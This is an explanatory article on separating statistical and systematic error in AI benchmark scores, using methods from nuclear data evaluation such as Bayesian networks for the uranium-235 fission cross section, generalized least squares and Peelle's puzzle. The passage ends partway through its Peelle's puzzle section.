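# Statistical and systematic error in AI benchmark scores: estimating each source separately, as in nuclear data evaluation

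## What statistical and systematic errors are, and how they enter a benchmark score

A benchmark measures what an AI model can do, using a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually a single percentage, so a model that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly scores 80%. Developers quote this score when they release a model, and customers use it to help choose between models.

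Every measurement has some error, which is its difference from the true value. Physicists divide this error into two parts. Statistical error is independent from one data point to the next, so averaging more data reduces it. Systematic error is shared by many data points, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. If someone weighs a bag of flour twenty times on a scale that reads 10 grams heavy, the readings will vary slightly, but their average will be about 10 grams too high.

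Physics papers often report statistical and systematic errors separately. Nuclear data evaluators, who combine many experiments into one recommended value, go further and estimate the systematic error of each experiment. AI developers usually publish a percentage with no error bar. When they do include one, it normally covers only statistical error.

### From question to percentage

Question-sampling error comes from the choice of questions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 problems from popular Python projects. Its makers could have chosen a different 500, which would have given every model a slightly different score. This error is larger for smaller benchmarks, such as GPQA-Diamond, a prominent set of 198 hard science questions.

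The model then answers inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools, enforces time limits and runs the loop in which it works. Models pick their words partly by chance, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, measured this run-to-run error with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was picked. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always take the most likely one. Setting it to zero didn't reduce the variation much, and scores still had a standard deviation, the typical spread around their average, of more than 1.5 points.

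All the answers pass through the same harness, so a fault in it affects many of them at once. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Limits on time, processor and memory also matter. After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on technical command-line tasks, recalibrated these limits for version 4.0, fewer runs ended in timeouts and errors.

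Next a grader marks each answer. The grader may be an answer key, a test program, a person or another language model, and any of these can mark consistently too high or too low, which is called grader bias. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After researchers fixed these problems and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't break down the 53-point increase, so the grader's share of it is unknown.

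Averaging the marks is the step that adds no error, provided no marks are missing. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure issues. If a model had solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

### An error that shrinks and an error that stays

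A score's standard error is the typical distance between that score and the one the model would get with unlimited data of the same kind. For questions with right-or-wrong answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For the model that scored 80% on 500 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues for routinely using this old formula on language models. The paper treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a "super-population" of possible questions. The standard error then describes how far the score typically shifts because of which questions were drawn. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% interval, so the interval here is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. With 50,000 questions instead of 500, the standard error falls to about 0.18 points and the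 interval narrows to plus or minus 0.35 points.

Now suppose the grader marks 3 points too high, so that the model's true accuracy is 77%. The score will be 3 points too high on average whether the benchmark has 500 questions or 50,000.

With the biased grader, the bigger benchmark's interval is less likely to contain the true score. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value over many repetitions. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, so if a hundred evaluators each drew fresh questions, about 95 of their intervals should contain the true value. With 500 questions, the biased grader's interval contains the true 77% only about 60% of the time. With 50,000 questions it practically never does, because the interval is much narrower but still centered near the wrong score.

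Flaws in the interval formula matter much less than a modest grader bias. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall is larger on smaller benchmarks.

An error can also be shared by only some of the questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. Using real results from Anthropic models, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points when treating all the questions as independent, and 1.34 when accounting for the shared passages. Adding passages would reduce the larger figure, while adding questions about the same passages would help little.

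### Covariance, prior and posterior

Covariance measures how much two errors vary together. When each error averages zero, the covariance is the average of their product over many repetitions. If one grader marks two models and is equally likely to score both 3 points too high or both 3 points too low, the product is always +9, so the covariance is 9. If each model has its own grader, and the graders' errors are the same size as before but independent of each other, the product is equally likely to be +9 or −9, so the covariance is zero.

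A positive covariance between two scores increases the error of their average but reduces the error of their difference. If the shared grader shifts both scores by 3 points, their average is also off by 3 points, but their difference is correct. Paired comparison, in which evaluators compare two models question by question, uses the same effect to cancel variation in question difficulty that affects both models. If two models each have a standard error of 1.8 points and answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is about 2.5 points. If they answer the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula gives 1.8 points.

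In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Their repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. The errors had mostly cancelled when agents were compared, so the faulty version was almost as useful for finding the best agent. However, it understated how much of the work an agent could do, in some cases by 12 points.

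If a model gets 10 questions out of 10 right, the standard-error formula gives zero, which would mean that ten questions are enough to know its accuracy exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what someone believes about an unknown quantity before taking the data into account. In the prior they recommend, every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After ten right answers, the posterior, which describes what the person believes after taking the data into account, places 95% of the probability between roughly 72% and 99.8%.

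Priors can be hard to avoid when estimating systematic errors. Barlow explains why in *Systematic Errors*, a guide for physicists. Repeating a measurement that has a purely systematic error gives the same result every time, so there is no spread from which to estimate the error. Sometimes a separate calibration experiment supplies the missing information. If there isn't one, the physicist has to quote a degree of belief.

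The biased grader can be calibrated. Before any check, an evaluator might believe that the grader is unbiased, give or take 3 points. People then re-mark a sample of answers by hand, and the comparison suggests that the grader scores 3 points too high, give or take 1.5. Weighting each piece of information by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives a posterior bias of 2.4 points, give or take 1.3. The best estimate of the model's accuracy is therefore 77.6% rather than 80%, with a total uncertainty of about 2.2 points with 500 questions and 1.4 points with 50,000. Adding questions beyond that would barely reduce the uncertainty, so money is better spent on checking the grader.

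### What counts as repetition, and what the score is for

The line between statistical and systematic error is less fixed than these examples suggest. *Appendix D1. Terminology* (1994), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines both in terms of a hypothetical infinite set of measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions. The statistical error of a result, which measurement scientists call random error, is the difference between the result and the mean of those measurements. The systematic error is the difference between that mean and the quantity's true value. Both errors therefore depend on which conditions stay the same and which quantity is being measured.

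Suppose a benchmark's 500 questions are easier than the population they were drawn from, which raises a model's score by 2 points. An evaluator who runs the model a hundred times on those questions gets the same 2-point error in every run, so the error is systematic. An evaluator who draws 500 new questions for each run gets easier sets in some runs and harder sets in others, so the error is statistical. If the evaluator only wants to know how the model does on the original 500 questions, the 2 points are not an error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this last case to a driving theory test with a published list of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

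Graders introduce error in the same way. Barlow describes a resistor with a nominal value of 100 ohms, give or take 10, whose actual value is perhaps 106. Every measurement with that resistor carries the same error, but the resistor was picked from many with a spread of values. A language model used as a judge is likewise one of many the evaluator could have picked. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting error. A judge's scores may favour one system over another, and the variance from this source (the square of its typical size) is divided by the number of judges, not the number of questions. Adding a second and third judge therefore reduces this variance, while asking a hundred times as many questions leaves it unchanged.

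NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* notes that a "random" component of uncertainty can become "systematic", and the reverse, when the quantity is used differently. Whether an error in a benchmark score is random or systematic therefore depends on how the score is used. For example, grader bias is systematic when scores are averaged over questions, but largely not when they are averaged over a panel of independent graders, so a description of it as systematic should specify which average is meant.

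### Error bars in AI and a proposal from physics

Miller's paper recommended reporting a standard error under each score, the number of questions beside it, and paired differences wherever two models are given the same test. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a later survey of methods, concludes that the tools exist but adoption is uneven. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors, for error bars* notes that more developers have begun to plot error bars, but that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. These error bars mostly show statistical error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that no benchmark separates out the variation due to prompt wording, temperature, or interactions between such factors.

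Andrey Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, discussed systematic error in a 2025 LessWrong post that he presented as an extension of Miller's paper. Physicists can report separate statistical and systematic uncertainties for a result, and Seryakov argues that AI researchers should do the same. His method is to list every condition that should not affect the result, then vary each one. If the result changes, the researcher either adds the change as a separate uncertainty or limits the conclusion to the conditions tested. Seryakov calls estimating systematic uncertainty "an art" with no mathematical foundation, and he leaves open how to turn the changes into a number. One option is to take the largest and smallest results, and another is to combine independent effects by their squares.

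Seryakov's own experiment began as a test for sexism. It put Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, into a two-player poker game with a weak hand, told it nothing about the opponent except a name, and measured how often it raised. Each name got 400 runs, and a baseline with no name got 1,000. With one male and one female name, the model treated the two differently, which looked like sexism. Seryakov then tried the five most popular names for boys and the five for girls in the United States. The pattern by sex disappeared, but the model was still biased for or against particular names. It played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. When Seryakov raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the biases moved to different names, some of them in the opposite direction.

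Some of that movement may be statistical. Ten names at two temperatures make twenty comparisons with a baseline, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them will look significant by luck. It is also debatable whether temperature is a source of error here. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in a measurement, because doing so changes the behaviour under study. In one of Miller's worked examples, a true/false test, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. On that view, the two halves of the poker experiment measured two different systems, and neither result was wrong. But the claim that "the model is biased against Charlotte" is not limited to one temperature. As evidence for that broader claim, the result at 0.7 has an error that another 10,000 runs at 0.7 would not have revealed.

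In the guide, Barlow disagrees that the mathematics is missing, and calls it a "widespread myth" that the standard techniques fail for systematic errors. The ordinary formula for combining errors still applies if one includes the covariances. When an effect is too complicated for algebra, one reruns the analysis with the doubtful parameter shifted up and down by its uncertainty and sees how far the result moves. The two physicists are perhaps talking about different stages of the work. Identifying the effects takes experience and suspicion, and Barlow agrees that statistics cannot do it. The arithmetic afterwards is routine if the parameter's uncertainty is known. A resistor's uncertainty is printed on the packet, but for the wording of a prompt or the choice of a harness, someone has to work out the uncertainty from data or state a prior and defend it.

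Nuclear data evaluators have had to estimate each source of error separately for every experiment they combine. Can we do the same for a benchmark score, estimating the errors from the choice of questions, the runs, the grader and the harness separately, each with its own uncertainty?

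## The uranium-235 fission cross section: an error estimate for every experiment

A cross section measures how likely a nuclear reaction is. When neutrons pass through a thin foil of uranium-235, some of them split a nucleus, a reaction called fission. The number of fissions is roughly the number of neutrons, times the number of uranium nuclei per unit of area, times the fission cross section. The cross section is therefore an area, and physicists give it in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁸ m²). It depends on the neutrons' energy, and in some ranges it rises and falls sharply within a few electronvolts (eV), the usual unit of energy for single particles.

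Reactor designers need the fission cross section of uranium-235. It is also one of the neutron data standards, a small set of reference reactions coordinated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Laboratories often measure other reactions relative to a standard and then multiply by the standard's value, so any error in the standard carries over into their results.

To measure the cross section, a laboratory counts fissions, subtracts those that stray neutrons caused, and divides by the number of neutrons and the number of nuclei in the foil. The count has a statistical error, and the other quantities add systematic errors. If a laboratory believes that its foil holds 2% less uranium than it really does, its cross section will be about 2% too high at every energy. A wrong correction for stray neutrons changes the result more at some energies than at others, so neighbouring points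 share an error that varies across the range.

Different laboratories make different mistakes, and their results often disagree. People who simulate reactors still need one value at each energy, so evaluators have to merge the experiments. Keeping only the newest experiment would throw away information. Averaging all the points equally would favour whichever laboratory published the most points, even though those points may all share the same error.

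### Five experiments and their unknown errors

In *Nuclear data evaluation with Bayesian networks*, Schnabel, Capote and colleagues (2021) merged five measurements of this cross section and estimated the systematic error of each. A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities, some measured and some unknown, with arrows showing which depend on which and a prior for each unknown. The datasets come from groups led by Blons (1971, 205 points), Migneco (1975, 308), Wagemans (1976, 155), Weston (1984, 482) and Paradela (2016, 310), for a total of 1,460 points. The paper gives their energy range as 7 to 9 keV (thousand electronvolts) in one place, but its table of priors has points from 7,001 to 11,998 eV, so the range is probably 7 to 12 keV.

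Each measured point is a sum of three parts:

measured value = t + s·t̄ + e·t

Here t is the true cross section at that energy and t̄ is its average trend, with the sharp rises and falls smoothed out. The systematic error s and the statistical error e are fractions of the true value. If both t and t̄ are 3 barns, s is +2% and e is −1%, the laboratory reports 3 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 3.03 barns. Taking the errors as fractions of the measured value instead makes the estimate too low, a mistake connected with what nuclear physicists call Peelle's puzzle. The full model also blurs the true cross section to match each experiment's energy resolution, and allows for a slight shift or stretch in each experiment's energy scale.

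The prior for each point's statistical error is 0 ± 3%. The prior for the systematic error is 0 ± 5%, except in Paradela's dataset, where the systematic error is fixed at zero. The priors on the cross section itself are so wide that the data determine its value.

The systematic error may vary with energy, but only smoothly. The model describes it by its values at energies 50 eV apart, 490 values across the five experiments, with straight lines between them. To keep the error smooth, the model constrains its second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. For three neighbouring values y₁, y₂ and y₃ at a spacing h, the second derivative is about (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)/h², which is zero when the three lie on a straight line. For each such triple, the model includes an invented observation that the second derivative is zero, give or take 10⁻⁶ per square electronvolt. Since h² is 2,500,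 the third value typically departs by about 0.25 percentage points from the straight line through the other two.

The evaluators can separate statistical from systematic errors because they assume that the systematic error varies smoothly with energy. If one of Weston's points lies above everything around it, that point most likely has a statistical error. If Weston's points lie above the other laboratories' for several hundred electronvolts, a systematic error in Weston's experiment is a better explanation, because independent errors would rarely all fall on the same side. If all five experiments rise together, the model attributes the rise to the cross section. Without the smoothness assumption, the systematic error could take any value at any energy, and nobody could distinguish it from statistical noise.

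By the same reasoning, the model cannot separate an error shared by all five experiments from a change in the true cross section, so it will include that error in its estimate of the cross section.

Weston's 482 points have independent statistical errors of about 3% each, which averaging reduces to about 0.14%. A systematic error of 1% across the whole range would be about seven times as large.

### The generalized least squares update

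Evaluators get from priors to posteriors with a formula called generalized least squares. When the measurements depend linearly on the unknowns and every prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve), it gives the exact posterior:

P = (SᵀV⁻¹S + U⁻¹)⁻¹

x̂ = P(SᵀV⁻¹r + U⁻¹u)

The symbols stand for lists and tables of numbers:

- r is the list of measured values.
- x̂ is the list of posterior estimates, one for each unknown.
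- u is the list of prior estimates of the same unknowns.
- U is the prior covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the square of each unknown's prior uncertainty, and the other entries hold the covariances between unknowns.
- V is the covariance matrix of the statistical errors. If these are independent, only its diagonal is nonzero.
- S has a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown. Each entry is the amount by which the measurement changes when that unknown increases by 1.
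- P is the posterior covariance matrix. The square roots of its diagonal entries are the posterior uncertainties.

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the superscript −1 inverts the matrix, which is the equivalent of dividing by it. The term SᵀV⁻¹S is the information from the measurements, and U⁻¹ is the information from the prior. The formula adds them, as in the earlier grader example, where each piece of information was weighted by the inverse square of its uncertainty.

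For example, suppose laboratory A measures a quantity as 104 and laboratory B measures it as 100, each with a statistical error of 1. B has no systematic error, while A's has mean zero and standard deviation 5. The two unknowns are the true value and A's systematic error. A's reading includes both, so its row in S is (1, 1), while B's includes only the true value, so its row is (1, 0). There is no prior information about the true value, so its entry in U⁻¹ is zero. The entry for A's systematic error is 1/5², or 0.04.

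The sum inside the brackets then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.04), and its inverse P has rows (0.963, −0.926) and (−0.926, 1.852). Multiplying through gives a true value of 100.1, with an uncertainty of √0.963, or about 1.0, and a systematic error of 3.7 for A, with an uncertainty of √1.852, or about 1.4. The negative entries in P mean that if the true value is higher than 100.1, A's error is probably smaller than 3.7.

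### Keeping the errors as unknowns

Evaluators have usually included the systematic errors in V instead. In the example, A's reading would then have a total variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and B's a variance of 1. The true value is the only unknown left, and the formula again gives 100.1 ± 1.0, but it no longer estimates A's systematic error.

*Conception and software implementation of a nuclear data evaluation pipeline* (Schnabel, Sjöstrand and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes errors from uncertainties. An error has one actual value, which nobody can measure directly, and the uncertainty is the width of the distribution describing what someone believes about that value. A covariance matrix contains only uncertainties and the relations between them, so to learn that laboratory A probably reads 3.7 too high, the evaluator has to include A's error in the calculation as a separate quantity.

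Keeping a shared error separate also makes large evaluations faster. If Weston's 482 points share an error and the evaluator includes it in V, every pair of points has a covariance, and the matrix for that one experiment has more than 230,000 nonzero entries. If the error is separate, V needs only its diagonal. The uranium network has 28,304 variables, but only 0.0025% of the entries in its prior covariance matrix are nonzero, and finding the best estimates took a few minutes.

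The main benefit for judging experiments is that evaluators can compare each error's posterior with its prior. In another example, Schnabel and colleagues merged 91 datasets on neutron reactions with iron-56 and gave each a prior systematic error of zero, give or take 10%. One dataset had a posterior error of −44%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. That is more than four times its prior uncertainty, so either something had gone badly wrong in the experiment or the prior was far too narrow. If the evaluators had folded the errors into a covariance matrix, they could still have noticed the misfit on a plot, but the calculation would not have given its size.

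### What an anchor does

In the two-laboratory example, B acts as an anchor, a measurement that people trust to have little or no systematic error. The estimate for A depends heavily on that trust. If either laboratory may be wrong, with the same prior of zero give or take 5, the disagreement of 4 splits evenly between them:

| Systematic error allowed beforehand | A's systematic error | B's systematic error | True value |
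|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5, B: none | 3.7 ± 1.4 | 0 (assumed) | 100.1 ± 1.0 |
| A: 5, B: 1 | 3.6 ± 1.6 | −0.1 ± 1.0 | 100.3 ± 1.4 |
| A: 5, B: 5 | 1.9 ± 3.6 | −1.9 ± 3.6 | 102.0 ± 3.6 |

In the last row, the readings determine the difference between the two errors, although the separate estimates for A and B look nearly useless. A's error exceeds B's by about 3.8, give or take 1.4. The readings don't change the estimate of the average of the two errors, which was zero, give or take 3.5, before the measurements and is exactly the same afterwards. Comparing laboratories shows only how much they differ, so finding where they stand relative to the truth requires an anchor or a prior.

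More readings don't help with this. Suppose each laboratory repeats its measurement a thousand times and the averages stay at 104 and 100. With B as a perfect anchor, the estimate of A's error becomes 4.0 give or take 0.04. Without an anchor, it becomes 2.0 give or take 3.5, hardly better than before. Adding laboratories helps if their errors are independent. Ten laboratories like these, with one reading each, would determine the true value to within about 1.6.

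As the middle row shows, a small systematic error in the anchor B, known to be about 1 or less, reduces accuracy only slightly. But a badly wrong anchor is worse than none. Suppose the true value is 104 and B reads 4 too low. An evaluator who trusts B will still conclude that the true value is 100.1 ± 1.0, and will wrongly attribute the gap to an error in A. The two readings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a gap of 4 is unremarkable if A's error could easily be 5.

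The same arithmetic would apply to two organisations that get different scores for the same AI model on the same benchmark. In the earlier grader example, the answers that people re-marked by hand were also an anchor, and the estimate of grader bias was only as accurate as the hand marking.

In the uranium example, Paradela's dataset was the anchor. The authors set its systematic error to zero "only for the sake of demonstration" and say this isn't a judgment on the quality of any experiment. In a simplified calculation where each of the five experiments has a single constant error with a prior of 5%, the average level of the cross section would be uncertain by about 2.2%, however many points the laboratories measured. Fixing Paradela's error at zero would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.17%, but almost all of that improvement would come from an assumption the authors don't claim to believe.

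### Hand-tuned priors and several best answers

Schnabel and colleagues call their examples proofs of concept and don't recommend them as replacements for established evaluations. They didn't try to base the priors on how each laboratory had worked. They adjusted the smoothness settings by hand until the fits looked good, guided by rough estimates of how fast a cross section should change. Methods exist for estimating such settings from data, but the researchers expect these methods to help less in complicated networks, where many combinations of settings explain the measurements about equally well.

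Priors can also combine in ways that aren't obvious from a table. The 5% prior applies separately to each value along the systematic error's curve, and the smoothness condition ties those values together. A smooth curve that is 5% from zero at one energy must also be far from zero at many others, and the prior penalizes each of those values. With the paper's numbers, the two conditions together give a prior uncertainty of roughly 1.4%, rather than 5%, at any one energy in the middle of the range. They also make errors about 750 eV apart nearly independent. An evaluator who thought an experiment could be 5% off across the whole range would need different settings.

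Because the errors are fractions of the true value, the measured value contains a product of two unknowns, s and t̄. This makes the problem nonlinear, so applying the formula once isn't enough. The authors used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which applies the formula around the best guess so far, checks whether the new guess fits the data and priors better, and repeats. It takes smaller steps when the linear approximation predicts the improvement badly.

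The algorithm climbs towards a peak of the posterior distribution, but the distribution had several peaks, and different runs ended on different ones. To find a good one, the authors adjusted the unknowns in stages. They began with the average trend of the cross section, then brought in the experimental errors, then the sharp rises and falls, and finally everything at once. They found this order by trial and error, and it doesn't guarantee that the final peak is the highest.

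The paper plots the estimated systematic errors of Blons's and Weston's experiments as curves, each with an uncertainty band. The bands come from an approximation around one peak of the posterior, so they don't include the possibility that another peak is nearer the truth. In the iron example, runs that ended on lower peaks gave noticeably different values for the physics model's parameters. An evaluator could check for this problem by starting from many different guesses and seeing whether the errors assigned to each experiment stay about the same.

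### Unrecognized uncertainty

Sometimes experiments disagree by more than their stated errors allow, even after evaluators have accounted for every cause they can think of. *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data* (Capote, Badikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding a term to the model for errors whose causes are unknown or only vaguely known. The smooth systematic error in the uranium example can serve as this term. Schnabel and colleagues point out that a careful study of the five experiments might trace much of it to known causes, but that the mathematics would not change.

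The scatter between experiments shows how much error their reported errors leave out. Suppose that laboratories A and B had reported only their statistical errors of 1. Their readings average 102, and each is two standard errors from that average. The sum of the squared distances, called chi-squared, is 4 + 4 = 8. For two readings and one fitted average, it should be about 1. To bring it down to 1, each laboratory needs an additional error of about 2.6, and the estimate of the true value becomes 102 give or take 2.0.

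Capote and colleagues advise against the common shortcut of multiplying every stated uncertainty by the same factor until chi-squared reaches its expected value, because it treats careful and careless experiments alike. They prefer to find out which datasets contribute most to the disagreement and why. They also suggest comparing groups of experiments that used different methods, and choosing the size of the missing error that makes the observed data most probable. A larger missing error makes wide disagreements less surprising, but it also spreads the probability over more possible results, so too large a value makes the observed data less probable.

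Two laboratories are far too few to estimate the additional error. In the example, the estimate is 2.6, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 90, so the estimate is nearly useless. With eleven laboratories, the 95% interval for their total spread would run from about 0.7 to 1.75 times the estimate, which is rough but usable.

One of the paper's real examples also has eleven datasets, which measure the ratio between the fission cross sections of uranium-238 and uranium-235. Several methods gave an unrecognized uncertainty of about 0.6% for neutrons of 9 MeV (million electronvolts). At 10 MeV the estimates ranged from 0.3% to 1.6%, depending on the method. Four laboratories had probably reported systematic uncertainties that were too small, whichever method was used. Tovesson's group, for example, had reported an average of 0.84%, while an analysis of the scatter gave 2.31%. But that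 analysis assumed that every laboratory's systematic error was drawn from the same distribution, so the 2.31% describes the experiments as a group more than Tovesson's in particular.

The scatter between results can't reveal every systematic error. We can't estimate a single experiment's systematic error this way, or tell how far an organisation's setup shifts a benchmark score that no one else has measured. Scatter also doesn't show a bias that every experiment shares, because the bias shifts all the results in the same way.

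Most early measurements of the uranium-235 fission cross section may have shared a bias. Measurements from the 1940s to the early 1960s, at energies between 20 keV and 1 MeV, were mostly higher than later ones. Capote and colleagues think the early laboratories may have subtracted too few of the fissions that stray neutrons produced. Scattered neutrons have lost energy, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 especially easily, so even a small number of them can add many fissions. Physicists who compared only these early experiments could have missed the bias.

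A newer, still unexplained discrepancy is between two methods of measuring how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. One method irradiates a sample and then counts the atoms that the captures produced, using an accelerator as a very sensitive mass spectrometer. The other times each neutron's flight to determine its energy and detects the radiation that follows a capture. For four nuclei measured both ways, the atom-counting results were on average about 11% lower. An unrecognized uncertainty of 5–7% might be enough to make the results consistent, but an evaluator with results from only one method would have had no reason to add that uncertainty.

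Experiments can agree with one another and still have a combined uncertainty that is too small. Fifteen measurements of the average number of neutrons that californium-252 emits per fission give a combined uncertainty of 0.13%, with a chi-squared close to its expected value. This calculation assumes that the experiments are independent. An estimate of the smallest realistic uncertainty, based on the physics of the measurements, is 0.23%. The experiments probably shared errors that nobody had listed, and averaging reduced these as if they were independent.

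In 2017 the neutron data standards project raised the figure to 0.42% by adding an unrecognized uncertainty. Capote and colleagues later concluded that the real problem was an incomplete account of known errors. They warn against using unrecognized uncertainty as "a cover-up for avoiding the hard work" of listing the causes one can find. Evaluators should add it only after they have corrected known biases, removed clearly wrong data and checked each experiment against a list of errors typical of its method.

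A wider error bar also can't correct a biased value. Some early measurements of neutron capture in thorium used thorium oxide samples that had probably absorbed water. The hydrogen in the water slowed the neutrons, and thorium captures slower neutrons more readily, so the measured cross section was too high. The results can't be corrected because nobody knows how much water the samples held. For errors of this kind, the paper generally favors discarding the data over adding an unrecognized uncertainty, because the biased values would still pull the average upwards.

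### Evaluation work in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators still differ in how much they try to learn about each experiment. In *Nuclear Data Evaluation Utilizing Bayesian Monte Carlo Methods*, Apgar, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) used about 2,600 points from 34 experiments to adjust a model of what happens when protons hit copper. If a dataset had no stated uncertainty, or one below 5%, they assigned it 15%. This is quick and stops overconfident datasets from dominating, but a dataset with a stated uncertainty of 4.9% is raised to 15%, while one at 5% is unchanged and so gets nine times as much weight under the usual inverse-square weighting. The rule also can't show whether a particular experiment's results are too high or too low.

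The team behind the main US library of nuclear data relies more on human judgment. According to *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (2025), which documents the latest version, reviewers compared evaluated uncertainties with reasonable lower limits and with bounds from the physics of the measurements. For uranium-234, they also compared the uncertainties with the spread of the experimental data. When a check suggested a problem, the evaluator had to judge whether the uncertainty was unrealistic.

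*The 2025 Evaluation of Experimental Thermonuclear Reaction Rates (ETR25)* (2026), which covers the nuclear reactions that power stars, comes closer to estimating errors automatically. Its hierarchical Bayesian model treats the sizes of some errors as unknowns with priors. If a dataset scatters more than its reported statistical errors can explain, the model estimates the extra scatter for that dataset. This scatter is an unreported statistical error, so a single dataset contains the evidence for it, which makes it easier to estimate than a systematic error. The model also finds points whose stated uncertainties are too small and gives them less weight.

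At the start of 2026, the project that maintains the neutron data standards had not yet decided which statistical method to use. An IAEA meeting report lists the treatment of unrecognized uncertainty among the essential topics for the next release. In January, Schnabel (2026) presented a rewritten version of the project's software that gives evaluators a choice of statistical methods. One possible extension is hierarchical modelling of "Uncertain Uncertainties". The same month, Neudecker (2026), in *Updates to the GMA database and 252Cf evaluations for the next release*, put six new datasets up for discussion. At least two of them measure the fission cross section of plutonium-239 relative to that of uranium-235, so an error in either cross section would affect how well they fit.

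## Peelle's puzzle: how a misdescribed shared error spoils the estimate

Peelle's puzzle, mentioned in the uranium example, can arise when evaluators calculate errors as fractions of the measured values instead of the true value. R. W. Peelle, a physicist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described it in an informal memorandum in October 1987, using an example with two measurements.

Two experiments measure the same quantity and get 1.5 and 1.0. Each result has an independent error of 10%, and the two share a further 20% error. Least squares combines the results into 0.88 ± 0.22, which is lower than either measurement. *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle's pertinent puzzle and its resolution* (Hanson, Kawano and Talou, 2004) reprints the memorandum in which Peelle asked under what conditions this result would be reasonable.

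### Where 0.88 comes from

Peelle took the percentages of the measured values. The result of 1.5 then has an independent error of 0.15 and a shared error of 0.3, and the result of 1.0 has errors of 0.1 and 0.2. Squaring and adding gives the variances, and the shared errors alone give the covariance:

- variance of the 1.5 result: 0.15² + 0.3² = 0.1125
- variance of the 1.0 result: 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
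- covariance: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

For two measurements of one quantity, the generalized least squares formula is a weighted average. The weights add up to 1 and make the variance of the average as small as possible. The weight on the 1.5 result is

(0.05 − 0.06) / (0.1125 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.06) = −0.01 / 0.0425 = −0.235

so the weight on the 1.0 result is 1.235. The estimate is −0.235 × 1.5 + 1.235 × 1.0 = 0.88. Its variance is (0.1125 × 0.05 − 0.06²) / 0.0425 = 0.048, and the square root of that is 0.22.

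The first weight is negative because the covariance is larger than the smaller of the two variances. When that happens, the estimate always falls outside the range of the measurements.

The reason is easier to see if the shared error is treated as a separate unknown, as in the uranium network. In Peelle's matrix, a shared error that raises the lower result by 0.2 raises the higher one by 0.3, so a positive shared error widens the gap between them. The results are 0.5 apart, but their independent errors would typically separate them by only about 0.18, so the formula attributes part of the gap to a positive shared error of 1.18 standard deviations. Removing that error lowers the higher result by 0.35, to 1.15, and the lower one by 0.24, to 0.76. Their average, weighted by their independent errors, is 0.88.

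### Errors relative to the true value

Now suppose the shared error comes from a calibration factor that both experiments used. Both measured the same quantity, so a factor that is 20% too high adds 20% of the same true value to each result. This doesn't cause the gap between them, so the gap is not evidence that the factor is wrong.

If the true value is μ and all the errors are fractions of it, each result has variance (0.1² + 0.2²)μ² = 0.05μ², and the covariance is 0.2²μ² = 0.04μ². The variances are equal, so each result gets a weight of one half and the estimate is 1.25. Its uncertainty is μ√(0.1²/2 + 0.2²) = 0.212μ, or about 0.27 with μ set to 1.25.

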